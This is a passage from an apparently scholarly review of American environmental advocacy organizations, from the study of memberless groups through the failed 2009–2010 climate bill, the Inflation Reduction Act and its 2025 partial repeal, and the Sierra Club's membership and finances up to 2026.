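Even with a stable share, memberless groups might have slowed the growth of membership groups. Walker and colleagues therefore looked at how often people founded new groups in the fields of peace, women's issues and human rights.

For peace groups, for example, they counted the new groups with members in each year from 1965 to 1997 and checked how many memberless groups had existed the year before. If memberless groups were using up the available donors and attention, fewer new membership groups should have appeared after years with many memberless ones. The model adjusted for other factors, including the number of existing membership groups, congressional hearings, press coverage, federal grants to states and cities, and disposable income. It also let the effect change direction as a field filled up, because early groups make a field respectable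 and give newcomers somebody to learn from, while later ones compete for the same money.

In peace and human rights, people founded more membership groups after years with many memberless ones, the opposite of crowding out. Women's groups showed slight crowding out, all of it before 1978. Walker and colleagues attribute this to the exclusion of women from law and public office, which made professional advocacy a poor option for them while membership groups were spreading. In all three fields, people founded more memberless groups after years with many membership groups.

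Some competition did appear in human rights, where the coefficients imply that beyond about 30 memberless groups, each additional one was associated with fewer new membership groups. The whole field never had more than 87 organizations, so it probably reached 30 memberless groups only near its peak, if at all.

Walker and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of group help each other, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence against crowding out. They had 33 yearly observations per field and eight explanatory variables, and in human rights people founded only two or three membership groups in an average year. A shared cause could also produce the pattern. People founded many more peace groups around the time Reagan took office, and fear of nuclear war would have encouraged them to start both kinds even if neither kind helped the other.

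Some memberless groups do help membership groups. The Industrial Areas Foundation, for example, has no members but sets up and supports community organizations in poor neighborhoods. Walker and colleagues also mention an organization whose paid canvassers recruit members for groups such as the Sierra Club, but the people they sign up are mostly checkbook members. Such recruiting would show up in the data as a healthy relationship between the two forms, yet it would do nothing about the loss that Skocpol and Putnam described.

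### What the directory leaves open

None of these detailed tests covers environmental groups. The directory lists them in several sections, and Walker and colleagues had detailed data for only one section. The best substitute is Frank Baumgartner's separate coding of 461 national environmental groups from the directory's 1961, 1970, 1980 and 1990 editions. The *Codebook for Encyclopedia of Associations Data on Environmental Groups* lists them by type of membership.

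| Type of membership | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals only | 186 | 40% |
| Mixture of individuals, organizations and state chapters | 81 | 18% |
| State chapters and organizations | 27 | 6% |
| Businesses, institutions or their representatives | 21 | 5% |
| Members of an unspecified kind | 58 | 13% |
| No membership indicated | 12 | 3% |
| Memberless | 76 | 16% |

Of the 461 groups, between 76 and 88 (16 to 19 percent) had no members, roughly half the share in the public affairs section. Even if every group in the unspecified row had no members, the share would be only 32 percent. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different coding rules, but environmental groups do not seem to have been unusually likely to lack members. At most 108 groups, or 23 percent, had state chapters.

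The codebook gives one total for all four editions, so it can't show a trend. The underlying data include each group's founding date, so a researcher could use them to check whether groups founded later were less likely to have members. *Encyclopedia of Associations* (Baumgartner, McCarthy and Bevan, 2025) gives yearly estimates of the number of associations on each policy topic, but these measure the size of a field and not what kinds of groups are in it.

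The directory also can't show what members did. Under the coding rules, NRDC and a hiking club would both count as membership groups. Walker and colleagues say they did not test whether membership had come to involve less participation, but they think it likely had.

They did make one indirect check. If national groups had turned into mailing lists, fewer of them should have had chapters. Instead, the share of membership groups in the public affairs section with regional, state or local chapters rose from about 21 percent in 1974 to more than 40 percent by 1998. This counts against Skocpol's argument, although a chapter can be an office with two employees, and an earlier study by McCarthy found that newer groups tended to have fewer chapters than older ones. These figures don't show what went on inside chapters, so researchers had to ask.

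### Local groups in North Carolina

Andrews and Edwards (2005), in *The Organizational Structure of Local Environmentalism*, tried to find every environmental group in one state. They chose North Carolina because it was close to the middle of the fifty states on measures such as environmental spending. They combined 27 sources, from national directories to lists of groups that had turned up at environmental events, and found 738 organizations, more than all the national groups in Baumgartner's four editions. They counted each local branch of a national group separately and included groups for which the environment was only one of several concerns.

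Kenneth Andrews and Bob Edwards then drew a random sample of groups for hour-long interviews in 2002 and 2003, and 59 percent took part. The groups fell into three types.

| How the group ran | Share | Branch of a larger organization | Had charitable or similar tax status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers only | 42% | 47% | 62% |
| Paid staff and volunteers | 31% | 43% | 95% |
| Paid staff only | 28% | 25% | 96% |

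Almost three-quarters of the groups used volunteers, and the most common type had no employees. If the sample was representative, about 300 environmental groups in North Carolina ran entirely on unpaid work. Most groups concentrated on a neighborhood, a county or a region of the state, and none described its main focus as global. Someone who studied only the headquarters in Washington and New York would miss nearly all of this activity. An earlier check by Andrews and Edwards found that national directories, the usual source for such research, would have missed most of the state's groups.

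They also found that the type of group made less difference to what groups did than one might expect. Volunteer groups were no more likely than staffed ones to take part in protests or boycotts. They lobbied state officials less and belonged to fewer coalitions, but they were more active in elections, probably because fewer of them had a tax status that forbade it. The old federated pattern had survived on a small scale among groups that worked on a single town, county or neighborhood. Of these, 60 percent were branches of larger organizations, compared with about a third of the other groups.

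According to the article's abstract, groups that mixed staff and volunteers reported more success at mobilizing people than groups that relied on either alone. But the differences were small and based on the groups' ratings of themselves. On a five-point scale, the scores were 3.80 for mixed groups, 3.65 for volunteer groups and 3.52 for fully staffed groups. Only the difference between mixed and fully staffed groups was statistically significant, and only by a lenient standard.

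The survey covers a single year, so it cannot show whether local activity had grown or shrunk since the 1960s. But the average group dated from the late 1980s, and only 11 percent were founded before 1970. Many small groups therefore started in the decades when, according to the critics, mailing-list membership was replacing local participation. Because small groups often don't last long, some of these may have only replaced earlier groups that left no record.

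### Local groups inside the Sierra Club

In 2003 the Sierra Club had 750,000 members, 62 chapters and 343 local groups beneath them. It recruited most members by mail, then assigned each one to a chapter and a group by address. Its leaders suspected that the local groups were achieving less than they could, and they let a team of researchers investigate. The team included Marshall Ganz, who had worked with Skocpol on the history of federations.

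For *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (2010), Andrews, Ganz and colleagues interviewed the chairs of 368 groups and chapters by telephone, a response rate of 91 percent. They also collected written surveys from 1,624 members of the elected committees that ran these groups and chapters. The published analysis covers only the local groups, about 180 of which had complete enough data.

The team measured success in three ways:

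- Public recognition. Chairs rated how accurate six statements were, such as whether local officials consulted the group and whether reporters turned to it. The average was 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5.
- Member engagement. Chairs estimated how many people took part in activities regularly or from time to time.
- Leader development. Committee members said whether volunteering had made them better at 19 skills, including running meetings, delegating and speaking in public.

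Andrews, Ganz and colleagues called this kind of success "public influence" in an earlier working paper from the project, *Effectiveness in Civic Associations*, and linked it to protecting the environment. The later term, recognition, is more accurate because officials can consult a group and then ignore it.

Very few members took part in their local groups. The median group had 1,091 members on its list, of whom 27 took part in anything and four gave at least five hours a week. If the average of 37 participants held for all 343 groups, about 12,700 of the club's 750,000 members were active locally. Membership had grown fiftyfold since 1960, but active participation had grown far less.

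Local groups also received little of the money. Dues were $39 a year, and the average group received $1,567 from the larger organization, or about 80 cents per member. Groups raised more than that themselves, largely from events and selling the club's calendars.

The researchers then asked whether the more successful groups differed from the rest more in their outside conditions, such as friendly local officials and strong allies, or in what their leaders did. The table gives the main results.

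| Feature of the group | Public recognition | Number of participants | Leaders' skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable local politics and allies | Higher | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| More members on the list | No gain | Higher, but only through core activists | No clear effect |
| More money from the larger organization | No gain | No gain | No clear effect |
| More core activists | Higher, until one allows for activities | Higher | No clear effect |
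| Committee works as a team | No clear effect | Higher | Higher |
| Group's own activities | Higher with campaigns and election work | Higher with outings | No clear effect |

In the simplest model, a group with twice as many members on its list had only about 18 percent more participants. A group with twice as many core activists (the people giving five hours a week) had about 40 percent more, and after allowing for core activists, the length of the list made no reliable difference. A group whose committee scored one point higher for teamwork, on a five-point scale, had nearly 30 percent more participants, other things being equal. One point is a big difference, since scores ranged only from 2.1 to 4.5.

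A successful mailing therefore does little by itself for an organization's chapters. It adds names to a local list, but most of those people never come to a chapter event. The Sierra Club had both a large mail program and active local groups, but the mail did not make the groups active. Outings did attract people, even a century after Colby led the first one, but they needed volunteers to lead them.

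Because the survey was done only once, it can't rule out that active groups attracted dedicated volunteers, rather than dedicated volunteers making groups active. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that activity has to come first, because a group can hardly attract participants without it. The results on recognition may partly reflect the optimism of some chairs, since the same chairs reported how active their group was, how favorable local politics were and how much attention the group got. The measures also overlap, because contacting the local media counted toward a group's activity score and appearing in them counted toward its recognition score.

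Han, Andrews and colleagues (2011), in *The Relationship of Leadership Quality to the Political Presence of Civic Associations*, used the same survey's data on 226 of the club's local units. They found that units with more skilled and committed leaders were more visible in local politics. This adds detail but is not independent confirmation. Every unit in the survey belonged to an organization with chapters, so neither article could test whether the club did better with chapters than it would have without them.

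### Mobilizing and organizing

Hahrie Han, a political scientist on the Sierra Club team, later studied why some chapters involve many more people than others. Her book How Organizations Develop Activists (2014) compares high-engagement and low-engagement chapters of two national associations, one environmental and one of doctors.

Han distinguished mobilizing, which means getting many people to take a quick action, from organizing, which means training people to lead others. A chapter that mobilizes might email 1,000 people about a petition and consider it a success if 50 sign. A chapter that organizes might then call some of the 50, ask one of them to run next month's meeting, show her how, and ask her to recruit two helpers. Some low-engagement chapters did neither and relied on a few dedicated people, whom Han called lone wolves, to write comments on regulations and testify at hearings.

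The high-engagement chapters used quick actions to find willing people and then gave those people real responsibility. This fits the Sierra Club results, in which a few committed people and a committee that worked together mattered more than a long membership list.

By this distinction, the wolf petition that Defenders of Wildlife mailed to its prospects was mobilizing, and a national office with a good list can mobilize people better than most chapters can. Organizing is slow, because someone has to get to know the recruits and accept that they will do some jobs badly at first. A group could organize without chapters, but it would still need people with the time to train others.

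Comparing a few chapters can't establish that organizing made the lively ones succeed, because they may have started with unusually energetic people whose energy explains both the organizing and the success. Han's field experiments partly address this problem. The organizations approached potential activists in different ways, assigned at random, so the people in each group should have been equally energetic on average. People were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when the organization treated them as if it wanted a relationship with them and not just a signature.

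Of the studies in this group, only these experiments can establish cause. But they cover early steps, and most people who attend one meeting never lead anything. The practical value of an approach also depends on how many people would have acted without it. If 2 percent of those contacted normally came to a meeting, an approach that raised attendance by half would bring in one more person for every hundred contacted. That could be well worth the effort for a local group with four core activists, but it would matter much less to a national office that wanted 100,000 letters sent to Congress within days.

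### Evidence on the six weaknesses

The critics' six charges fared very differently, partly because researchers tested some of them and hardly touched others.

None of these studies tested whether members have a voice, meaning the power to overrule the staff. However, about 20 percent of Sierra Club members voted in the club's fiercely contested 2004 board election. That turnout is low, but it amounts to some 150,000 people, perhaps twelve times as many as took part in local groups. A postal ballot can evidently reach checkbook members who would never come to a meeting, provided the election is contested.

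The Baumgartner coding gives some support to the charge that the agenda follows what raises money. It put 158 of the 461 national groups under wildlife protection and only five under toxic substances. Wildlife appeals raise money well by mail, but many of these groups grew out of older clubs of birdwatchers and hunters, so fundraising may not be the reason there are so many. In North Carolina, where groups depended less on national mailings, the most common concerns included sprawl, farming, and waste and recycling, as well as nature protection.

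Dependence on patrons also went largely untested. Andrews and colleagues report that dues supplied 28.6 percent of the Sierra Club's revenue in 2002, the highest share among the national environmental groups with comparable figures. The other 71.4 percent included small donations, so it is only an upper limit on the share that came from patrons.

The Sierra Club study bears most directly on civic leadership, where the critics were partly right. The club had to fill about 12,500 volunteer posts, 10,000 of them local. That is about 29 posts per group, compared with a dozen or so in a typical chapter of the old federations. Committee members held an average of 2.35 posts each, so if they were typical, some 5,300 people did the work, more than an organization with only a mailing list would need. But when the club's leaders rated whether the work had improved their skills, the average answer was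 3.1 out of 5, barely above neutral. The study also had no comparison group of checkbook members, so it cannot show that the leaders learned more than they would have elsewhere.

The claim that the groups have a thin presence in electoral districts has better support. Sarah Anderson's *Joining Up* (2013) uses 1996 membership counts by zip code for NRDC, the National Wildlife Federation and the Nature Conservancy. The average zip code had about 8,800 residents. The median one had two NRDC members, three Federation members and four Conservancy members, while a few places had hundreds. The three memberships were also concentrated in the same places, so combining the lists would not have extended the movement's reach much. Anderson had found earlier that members of Congress with more environmental group members in their districts voted for environmental bills more often. Group members may influence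 those votes, or they may only live in districts that elect sympathetic politicians. Better tests depend on the groups' cooperation, and five, including EDF and the National Audubon Society, refused to give her their figures.

Having chapters did not give environmental groups a broad social base. Half of the Sierra Club's local leaders had a graduate degree, only 12 percent had not finished college, and their average age was 54. Leaders without a college degree reported learning more than the others did, as Skocpol's account of the old federations would predict, but the club had few such leaders. In North Carolina, groups run entirely by volunteers were no more likely than fully staffed ones to say that their approach included protecting poor and minority communities from pollution.

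## The defeat of the climate bill, 2009 to 2010, and its later reading

Drawing people to meetings and gaining recognition from local officials are much smaller achievements than winning a new national law. The best-known test of whether groups run by professional staff can win one is the federal climate bill of 2009 and 2010. EDF, NRDC and their allies prepared for years and put probably more money behind it than environmentalists had ever put behind a bill, but the bill failed.

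The bill would have created a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total greenhouse gas emissions, lowers the limit over time, and issues permits that add up to it. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply sell spare permits to companies that can't.

### From the House to the Senate

Congress had used emissions trading before. In 1990 EDF worked with a Republican White House on a trading system for the pollution that causes acid rain, and emissions fell at a lower cost than expected. Bills to do the same for greenhouse gases won 43 votes in the Senate in 2003, 38 in 2005 and 48 in 2008. They needed 60 to end a filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a vote.

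To find the missing votes, EDF, NRDC and a few other groups negotiated a draft with more than two dozen large companies through a coalition called the United States Climate Action Partnership. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), the companies were supposed to bring in Republicans because Democrats from states with fossil fuels reliably vote against carbon controls.

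The House passed the bill on June 26, 2009, by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans for it and 44 Democrats against. That August, protesters from the new conservative Tea Party movement shouted at House Democrats at town hall meetings. In January 2010 a Republican, Scott Brown, won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, which reduced the Democrats from 60 seats to 59. An oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April, which made it harder to offer oil-state senators concessions in return for their votes. Harry Reid, the Senate Democratic leader, gave up in July without holding a vote on any climate bill.

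### Skocpol's explanation

Theda Skocpol already thought that advocacy groups had lost power by giving up organized members when the Rockefeller Family Fund commissioned her to study the defeat. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol 2013) compared the climate campaign with the campaign for President Obama's health care law. Both bills were huge and complicated, came before the same Congress during the same recession, and faced attacks from the Tea Party, but only the health bill became law.

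She traced part of the difference to a network called Health Care for America Now. It linked unions, consumer groups and community organizations in dozens of states, and signed contracts with a lead organization in each state to deliver local events. It raised $47 million, including $27 million from one foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies, which began giving in early 2008. Its main demand was a public insurance plan. When Brown's victory endangered the whole bill, the network dropped that demand and had its local groups press House Democrats to pass what was left.

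The climate campaign spent more money but did less organizing. Its leaders had insiders negotiate the bill's text and advertising people try to win public support for climate action in general. Skocpol wrote that the campaigners treated the public as "a kind of background chorus." In a May 2009 Rasmussen poll, only 24 percent of Americans said they knew what "cap and trade" meant. A field campaign, Clean Energy Works, reportedly put about 200 organizers into 28 states, but it started after the House had voted, and it spent about $50 million on advertising.

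Her second line of evidence is that Republicans in Congress moved much further from Democrats on the environment than Republican voters did. The League of Conservation Voters scores every member of Congress from 0 to 100 on environmental votes. The gap between the average Democratic and Republican scores was 29 points in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. As late as 2006, Republicans and Democrats in Gallup's polls were about 10 to 15 points apart on whether the country spent too little on the environment.

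Voters started to follow the politicians in 2007. Gallup found that the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming had risen from 26 percent in 2004 to 41 percent in March 2007, after Al Gore's film on the subject. Skocpol argues that conservative media then set out to reverse this. Fox News ran 37 stories on climate change in 2005 and 190 in 2007, and in February 2007 it began presenting the science as a hoax. Skepticism rose sharply, mostly among Republicans. The groups kept courting John McCain, who had sponsored the bills of 2003 and 2005, even though he was by then voting against environmentalists as often as his party's leaders did.

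The voting scores are her strongest evidence, since environmentalists compiled them every year and could have consulted them at the time. The primary elections that she says frightened Republican senators are weaker evidence. Robert Bennett of Utah lost his party's nomination in May 2010, early enough to influence them, but Mike Castle, one of the eight House Republicans who had voted for the climate bill, did not lose his until September.

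Skocpol concluded that the groups had bargained in Washington without organized support in the states. When the companies failed to deliver Republican senators' votes, the groups had nobody else to call on.

### The recession, the White House and the filibuster

Many environmentalists blamed the economy. Nisbet (2011), in *Climate Shift*, points out that public concern peaked in 2006 and 2007, when unemployment was at its lowest in a decade, and fell as unemployment rose. Skocpol replies that concern began falling in mid-2007, before the economy collapsed, and that the health bill passed during the same recession. The second reply is weaker, because a recession could easily defeat the climate bill but not the health bill. The health bill offered help to people who might lose their insurance along with their jobs, while the climate bill would have raised energy prices, and opponents were telling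 families that it would cost them up to $3,100 a year.

Dan Lashof of NRDC blamed Obama for not putting climate ahead of health care. Skocpol had interviewed campaigners for both bills, and both groups complained that the president was passive. Obama had included revenue from cap-and-trade in his first budget, and an aide to one of the House bill's sponsors said it would not have passed without the White House. When environmentalists asked for more help in the Senate, Obama's chief of staff told them "to get me some Republicans." Obama did not ignore the bill, but this evidence doesn't show what would have happened if the Senate had taken up climate first, while he was more popular.

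The most serious alternative to Skocpol's account is that the filibuster defeated the bill. After Brown's election, Democrats finished the health law by passing the Senate's earlier bill in the House and amending it through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. But in April 2009 the Senate had voted 67 to 31 against using reconciliation for cap-and-trade. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* argues that without the filibuster, or with a later recession, the bill would have passed and everyone would be praising the insiders' strategy.

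The bill might have passed under a simple majority, but that is far from certain. With 59 seats and the vice president's vote, Democrats could have lost only nine of their senators, and ten Democrats had voted against a cap in 2003, when it was much less likely to become law. The groups also knew about the filibuster and chose their strategy to overcome it.

### Who had more money

Environmental leaders said fossil fuel companies and their allies had outspent them. Matthew Nisbet, a communication scholar at American University, checked this using tax returns and annual reports for 2009 and concluded that the campaign for the bill may have been the best-financed political cause in American history. His critics used many of the same figures to reach the opposite conclusion.

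| Measure, 2009 | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated spending on climate and energy (Nisbet) | $394 million | $259 million |
| Part of that spending free of lobbying limits (from Nisbet's percentages) | about $75 million | about $220 million |
| Lobbying on all issues, including companies on each side (Nisbet) | $229 million | $272 million |
| Lobbying on all issues, environmental groups against the oil and gas industry (Center for Responsive Politics) | $22.4 million | $175 million |
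| Advertising, not all of it on climate (Nisbet) | $47.7 million | $167 million |

The first row depends partly on guesses. Many environmental groups report what they spend on climate and energy, but the conservative think tanks do not. Where figures were missing, Nisbet assumed 10 percent of program spending for most of the think tanks and for the big land and wildlife groups, 25 percent for the US Chamber of Commerce and 50 percent for the American Petroleum Institute. Thomas Webler, a social scientist quoted in Grist's *Opponents of climate bill far outspent environmentalists* (2011), tested the assumption on the World Wildlife Fund. To reach Nisbet's figure of more than $22 million, the fund would have had to spend more than its whole public education budget of about $20 million on climate. But the land and wildlife groups account for only about $78 million of the environmental total,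 which is still $316 million without them.

The larger problem with comparing the totals is that most of the environmental money was subject to limits on lobbying. The tax code limits lobbying by charities, as the Sierra Club had learned in 1966, and only 19 percent of the environmental money was free of those limits. The share was 85 percent for the opponents, most of whose money belonged to trade associations. The opponents therefore had about three times as much money free of the limits. Nisbet reported both percentages, but his overview gave more weight to the totals.

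Nisbet's lobbying comparison is weaker still. He counts everything that companies such as General Electric, BP and Bank of America spent on lobbying, on any subject, toward the environmental side's total. Robert Brulle, the sociologist who studied environmental grants with Craig Jenkins, called this "extremely dubious" and withdrew as a reviewer of the report. Nisbet had warned that the totals measured each side's capacity for influence, not its spending on the bill. That caveat is fair, but a company's capacity doesn't help a campaign if the company uses it for something else.

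Joseph Romm, the climate blogger who wrote the Grist reanalysis, preferred the ratio of nearly eight to one in the table's fourth row. That ratio has the same flaw, because it counts everything the oil and gas industry spent on lobbying, including lobbying about taxes and drilling. Outside observers were also divided. The journalist Keith Kloor reported that an editorial in the journal Nature had sided with Nisbet.

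Skocpol thought Nisbet had considerably overstated the reformers' resources, but she agreed that they were probably better funded than in any earlier fight over an environmental law, and so had the means to organize. She put the budget of Gore's group, the Alliance for Climate Protection, too high, at $80 million to $100 million a year. Nisbet found that the group and its lobbying arm spent $115 million in 2008 and 2009 together. That total is still more than twice the health network's budget.

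Spending may not have decided the outcome. Nisbet cites Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, who studied nearly 100 policy issues and found that the side with less money was no more likely to lose.

Nisbet is more reliable on where the environmental money came from. The hedge fund manager Julian Robertson gave EDF more than $40 million between 2005 and 2009, over a quarter of what it spent on climate. Nine foundations following a shared 2007 plan, which had cap-and-trade near the top of its recommendations, made 1,248 grants worth $368 million from 2008 to 2010. Twenty-five organizations received nearly half of that money. Nisbet says the foundations shaped, if not defined, the movement's agenda. EDF had already been promoting emissions trading for two decades, so the funding looks more like channeling than taming. The funding left the movement with little else prepared when the plan failed.

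### What a comparison of two bills can establish

The two campaigns differed in their organization and in most other ways that might matter. Health care had been a Democratic goal for decades. Its supporters could pass a bill with Democratic votes alone, and in December 2009 all 60 members of the party's Senate caucus voted for it, while climate campaigners needed Republicans from the start. The health law also offered people visible benefits, and its supporters could finish it by a simple majority. With only two cases and at least four other differences between them, nobody can tell how much the state network contributed.

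The network's importance is also uncertain. Senate insiders whom Skocpol interviewed dismissed it, and her account of its work draws heavily on a book by Richard Kirsch, who ran it. A later study, *The Impact of Philanthropy on the Passage of the Affordable Care Act*, relied most on Kirsch and the network's Pennsylvania director, who knew the most about what the network did but also had the most reason to think it worked.

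Even if the network was decisive, it was a coalition funded by a patron, and it reached people through existing unions and community groups. Its example supports the view that a campaign needs people in the districts, but it doesn't show that each environmental group needs its own chapters.

Environmentalists already had some organizations with members in the states. The National Wildlife Federation, which had state affiliates, belonged to the partnership with the companies until 2009 and kept supporting the bill after it left. The Sierra Club had chapters in every part of the country, but it wavered on supporting the partnership's plan and was angry when Senate negotiators offered to give up the EPA's authority over greenhouse gases. Members in the states do little to help pass a bill that their organization doesn't much like, and the negotiators had not written their bill with such organizations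 in mind.

Skocpol's two arguments are also in tension. If Republican senators would have refused any climate bill, a better network in the states could have won over only the Democratic holdouts, and their votes would not have been enough. She seems to accept this, since she does not claim that a different campaign would have won in 2010, and she expected no good opportunity until after 2016. Her case is strongest as a criticism of the plan, because advertising and business allies won no Republican votes in the Senate and the groups had made no other preparations.

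### The 2022 law and its partial repeal

Twelve years later, Democrats passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022. It contained no cap on emissions. It offered tax credits and other subsidies, then estimated at about $370 billion over ten years, to people and companies that bought or built clean energy. It passed the Senate through reconciliation with the votes of 50 senators and the vice president, and no Republican in either chamber voted for it. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, settled the final terms in private talks with Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia.

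This counts against Skocpol's claim that insider bargaining could not produce a major climate law. But she was right that Republicans would not vote for one, and that a law is easier to pass if it hands out benefits. Insiders were also not solely responsible for the law, since protest groups formed after the 2010 defeat had made climate a higher priority for Democrats. The filibuster explanation fits best, because Democrats did pass a climate law, though without a vote to spare, once they wrote one that needed no Republican votes.

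In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to repeal much of it. The credits for electric cars ended that September, and those for home improvements such as heat pumps ended at the end of the year. Republicans also set early deadlines for wind and solar projects, but they mostly kept the credits for nuclear power, battery storage and carbon capture.

Political scientists had given reasons to expect the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 to last. Skocpol argued in 2013 that the most durable reforms create their own defenders, as Social Security did when it turned retired people into a voting bloc. Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in 2015 that subsidies for clean energy would build up industries with a stake in climate policy. This seemed to be happening in August 2024, when 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all the credits. But the following July, only two House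 Republicans voted against the partial repeal. The credits that survived were mostly for industries that Republicans already liked, which gives Meckling's argument some support.

The repeal fits Skocpol's view that a law needs an organized public behind it. The health law, by contrast, survived in 2017, when Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. After months of crowded town hall meetings, their attempt to repeal it failed in the Senate by one vote. But the 2025 act also cut hundreds of billions of dollars from Medicaid, the health program for poor people, even though Medicaid had far more beneficiaries and better organized defenders than the climate credits. Republicans had won the 2024 elections and wanted money for tax cuts, which may be enough to explain both the repeal and the Medicaid cuts.

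Skocpol recommended charging for carbon and paying the proceeds to every citizen in equal shares, so that ordinary people would have a reason to defend the policy. Canada and Switzerland have partly tried this. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found in 2022 that the rebates in both countries had done little to increase support for carbon taxes, and that many Canadians underestimated how much they were getting. Canada stopped charging consumers for carbon in April 2025, and the rebates ended with the charge.

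## Rebuilding local participation, and the Sierra Club's losses, 2010 to 2026

The failure of the climate bill in 2010 convinced many activists that the movement needed more people outside Washington. Three organizations that grew over the following decade offered them different ways to take part. 350.org set dates for protests, Citizens' Climate Lobby had local chapters whose members visited their representatives in Congress, and the Sunrise Movement let people set up their own local groups. None of the three was built around a national board elected by its members. The Sierra Club had both chapters and an elected board, but in the 2020s it lost members, laid off staff and dismissed its executive director.

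### Protests, chapters and hubs

The writer Bill McKibben and several young graduates of Middlebury College in Vermont started 350.org in 2008. It had no membership to join. People took part by finding an event on the website or registering their own, and the staff supplied the date, the message and some advice. The group counted about 5,200 events in 181 countries on its day of action in October 2009. The staff and an appointed board chose the targets. Foundations, including the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, paid for much of the work, and individuals gave small amounts online.

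350.org is best known for helping to stop Keystone XL, a pipeline that would have carried oil from the Alberta tar sands. In the late summer of 2011, police arrested more than 1,200 people at a sit-in against it outside the White House. President Obama refused the permit in 2015, President Trump revived the project, and President Biden canceled it on his first day in office. Nebraska ranchers and tribal nations had also fought the pipeline, so 350.org can claim only part of the credit. In November 2025, 350.org announced it would suspend its programs in the United States because its income had fallen by about a quarter. Many local groups that use the 350 name are legally separate and could carry on.

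Citizens' Climate Lobby, which Marshall Saunders founded in 2007, comes closer to the old chapter model. Each chapter covers a congressional district, and joining is free. A newcomer takes an introductory call, attends a monthly chapter meeting, practices lobbying with experienced volunteers, and may be lobbying in a congressional office within a few months. In Hahrie Han's terms, this is organizing, while 350.org's days of action were mostly mobilizing. Volunteers run the chapters, but the national organization chooses the policy. It advocates charging for carbon and paying the proceeds to households, much as Skocpol recommended. Individual donors supply much of the money, and foundations have given to its charitable arm. The organization had more than 400 American chapters around 2020 and still has several hundred.

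Its volunteers helped two Florida congressmen, a Republican and a Democrat, start the Climate Solutions Caucus in the House in 2016. Members had to join in pairs, one from each party, and the caucus had about 90 members by 2018. That July, the House voted on a resolution condemning carbon taxes, and most of the caucus's Republicans voted for it. Polite constituents in the right districts had persuaded Republicans to join the caucus, which required little of them, but not to support the policy.

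Young organizers, several of them from campaigns to make universities sell their fossil fuel shares, launched the Sunrise Movement in 2017. Newcomers joined an online call and then joined a nearby hub or started one. Any three people could act in Sunrise's name if they followed its principles. National staff planned the main campaigns, and each hub decided how much to take part. Sunrise counted more than 400 hubs in 2020, but many went quiet afterward. It raised money from small donors and foundations such as the Wallace Global Fund. Some climate organizers of this generation later moved to campaigns about AI.

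In November 2018 Sunrise occupied Nancy Pelosi's office and demanded a House committee to draft a Green New Deal, a plan for public spending on clean energy and jobs. It wanted the committee to exclude members who took money from fossil fuel companies. Two months later the House created a committee on the climate crisis, but without that ban or the power to write bills. Still, Sunrise had changed what Democrats talked about within weeks, which the insiders of 2009 never managed.

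Federations may be very hard to build now. David Karpf, who studies social movements and sits on the Sierra Club's board, calls federated organizations "uniquely powerful and nearly impossible to start from scratch" in *Every generation gets to recreate the environmental movement* (2025). He also thinks the pandemic was especially damaging to volunteer-led groups, because people who met only on video calls lost the trust that had held them together. If he is right, the few surviving federations are worth considerable effort to keep.

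### How many people left the Sierra Club

In *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart* (New York Times, November 2025), Fahrenthold and Brown reported that the club had lost 60 percent of the four million "members and supporters" it claimed in 2019. It had also laid off employees in three rounds since 2022 while trying to close a projected $40 million deficit.

Most of those four million people had never been members. *What the Hell Happened To The Sierra Club?*, a post on the law professors' blog Legal Planet, quotes the Times article's explanation of the figure. The club counted both members and casual supporters as "champions." By August 2025 the number of champions had fallen to 1.5 million. The club said that in 2023 it had cut back its efforts to recruit casual supporters, but the Times pointed out that most of the decline came before then.

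*Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage* gave a much higher figure of 3.38 million members and supporters, including active email lists. Her total cannot be compared with the Times's because the two evidently include different people. Blackford, a longtime board member who became executive director in September 2025, said that nonprofits had judged themselves by the length of their lists until 2022, and that the club now follows measures such as retention and event attendance.

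The number of paying members is a more reliable measure. The Sierra Club's audited *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) list about 690,500 members at the end of 2023 and 612,000 a year later.

| What was counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| "Champions" (the Times) | 4 million (2019) | 1.5 million (August 2025) |
| Members and supporters, with active email lists (Blackford) | – | 3.38 million (November 2025) |
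| Members (audited accounts) | 690,500 (end of 2023) | 612,000 (end of 2024) |
| Average print run of the magazine (tax filings) | over 620,000 (2020 filing) | over 355,000 (first half of 2025) |

The Times also reported that dues-paying membership had fallen 27 percent since the start of 2021. If the club still had close to 612,000 members in August 2025, it had roughly 840,000 at the start of 2021. That loss is serious, but it is less than half as steep as the headline figure. It took the club back to about its size in 1990, when it had 630,000 members.

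The magazine's print run fell by 43 percent, faster than membership. The club may have made part of that cut to save on paper, since it also went from six issues a year to four.

The Sierra Club's latest tax return, *Form 990* (2026), covers only the first half of 2025, so it gives no membership total for 2026. In February 2026 Blackford told a reporter that membership was rising again, but *The Sierra Club has a plan to fight Trump* (McDonnell, 2026) gives no number for the increase.

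### Revenue, payroll and the $40 million deficit

The club's income did not collapse along with its lists. ProPublica's *Sierra Club* page collects the figures from its tax returns.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Staff pay, excluding executives ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 116.0 | 112.5 | 44.3 |
| 2017 | 141.4 | 128.4 | 49.3 |
| 2018 | 143.7 | 141.9 | 50.5 |
| 2019 | 156.7 | 150.4 | 63.3 |
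| 2020 | 152.3 | 153.6 | 73.9 |
| 2022 | 167.5 | 169.4 | 80.2 |
| 2024 | 169.0 | 171.8 | 82.6 |

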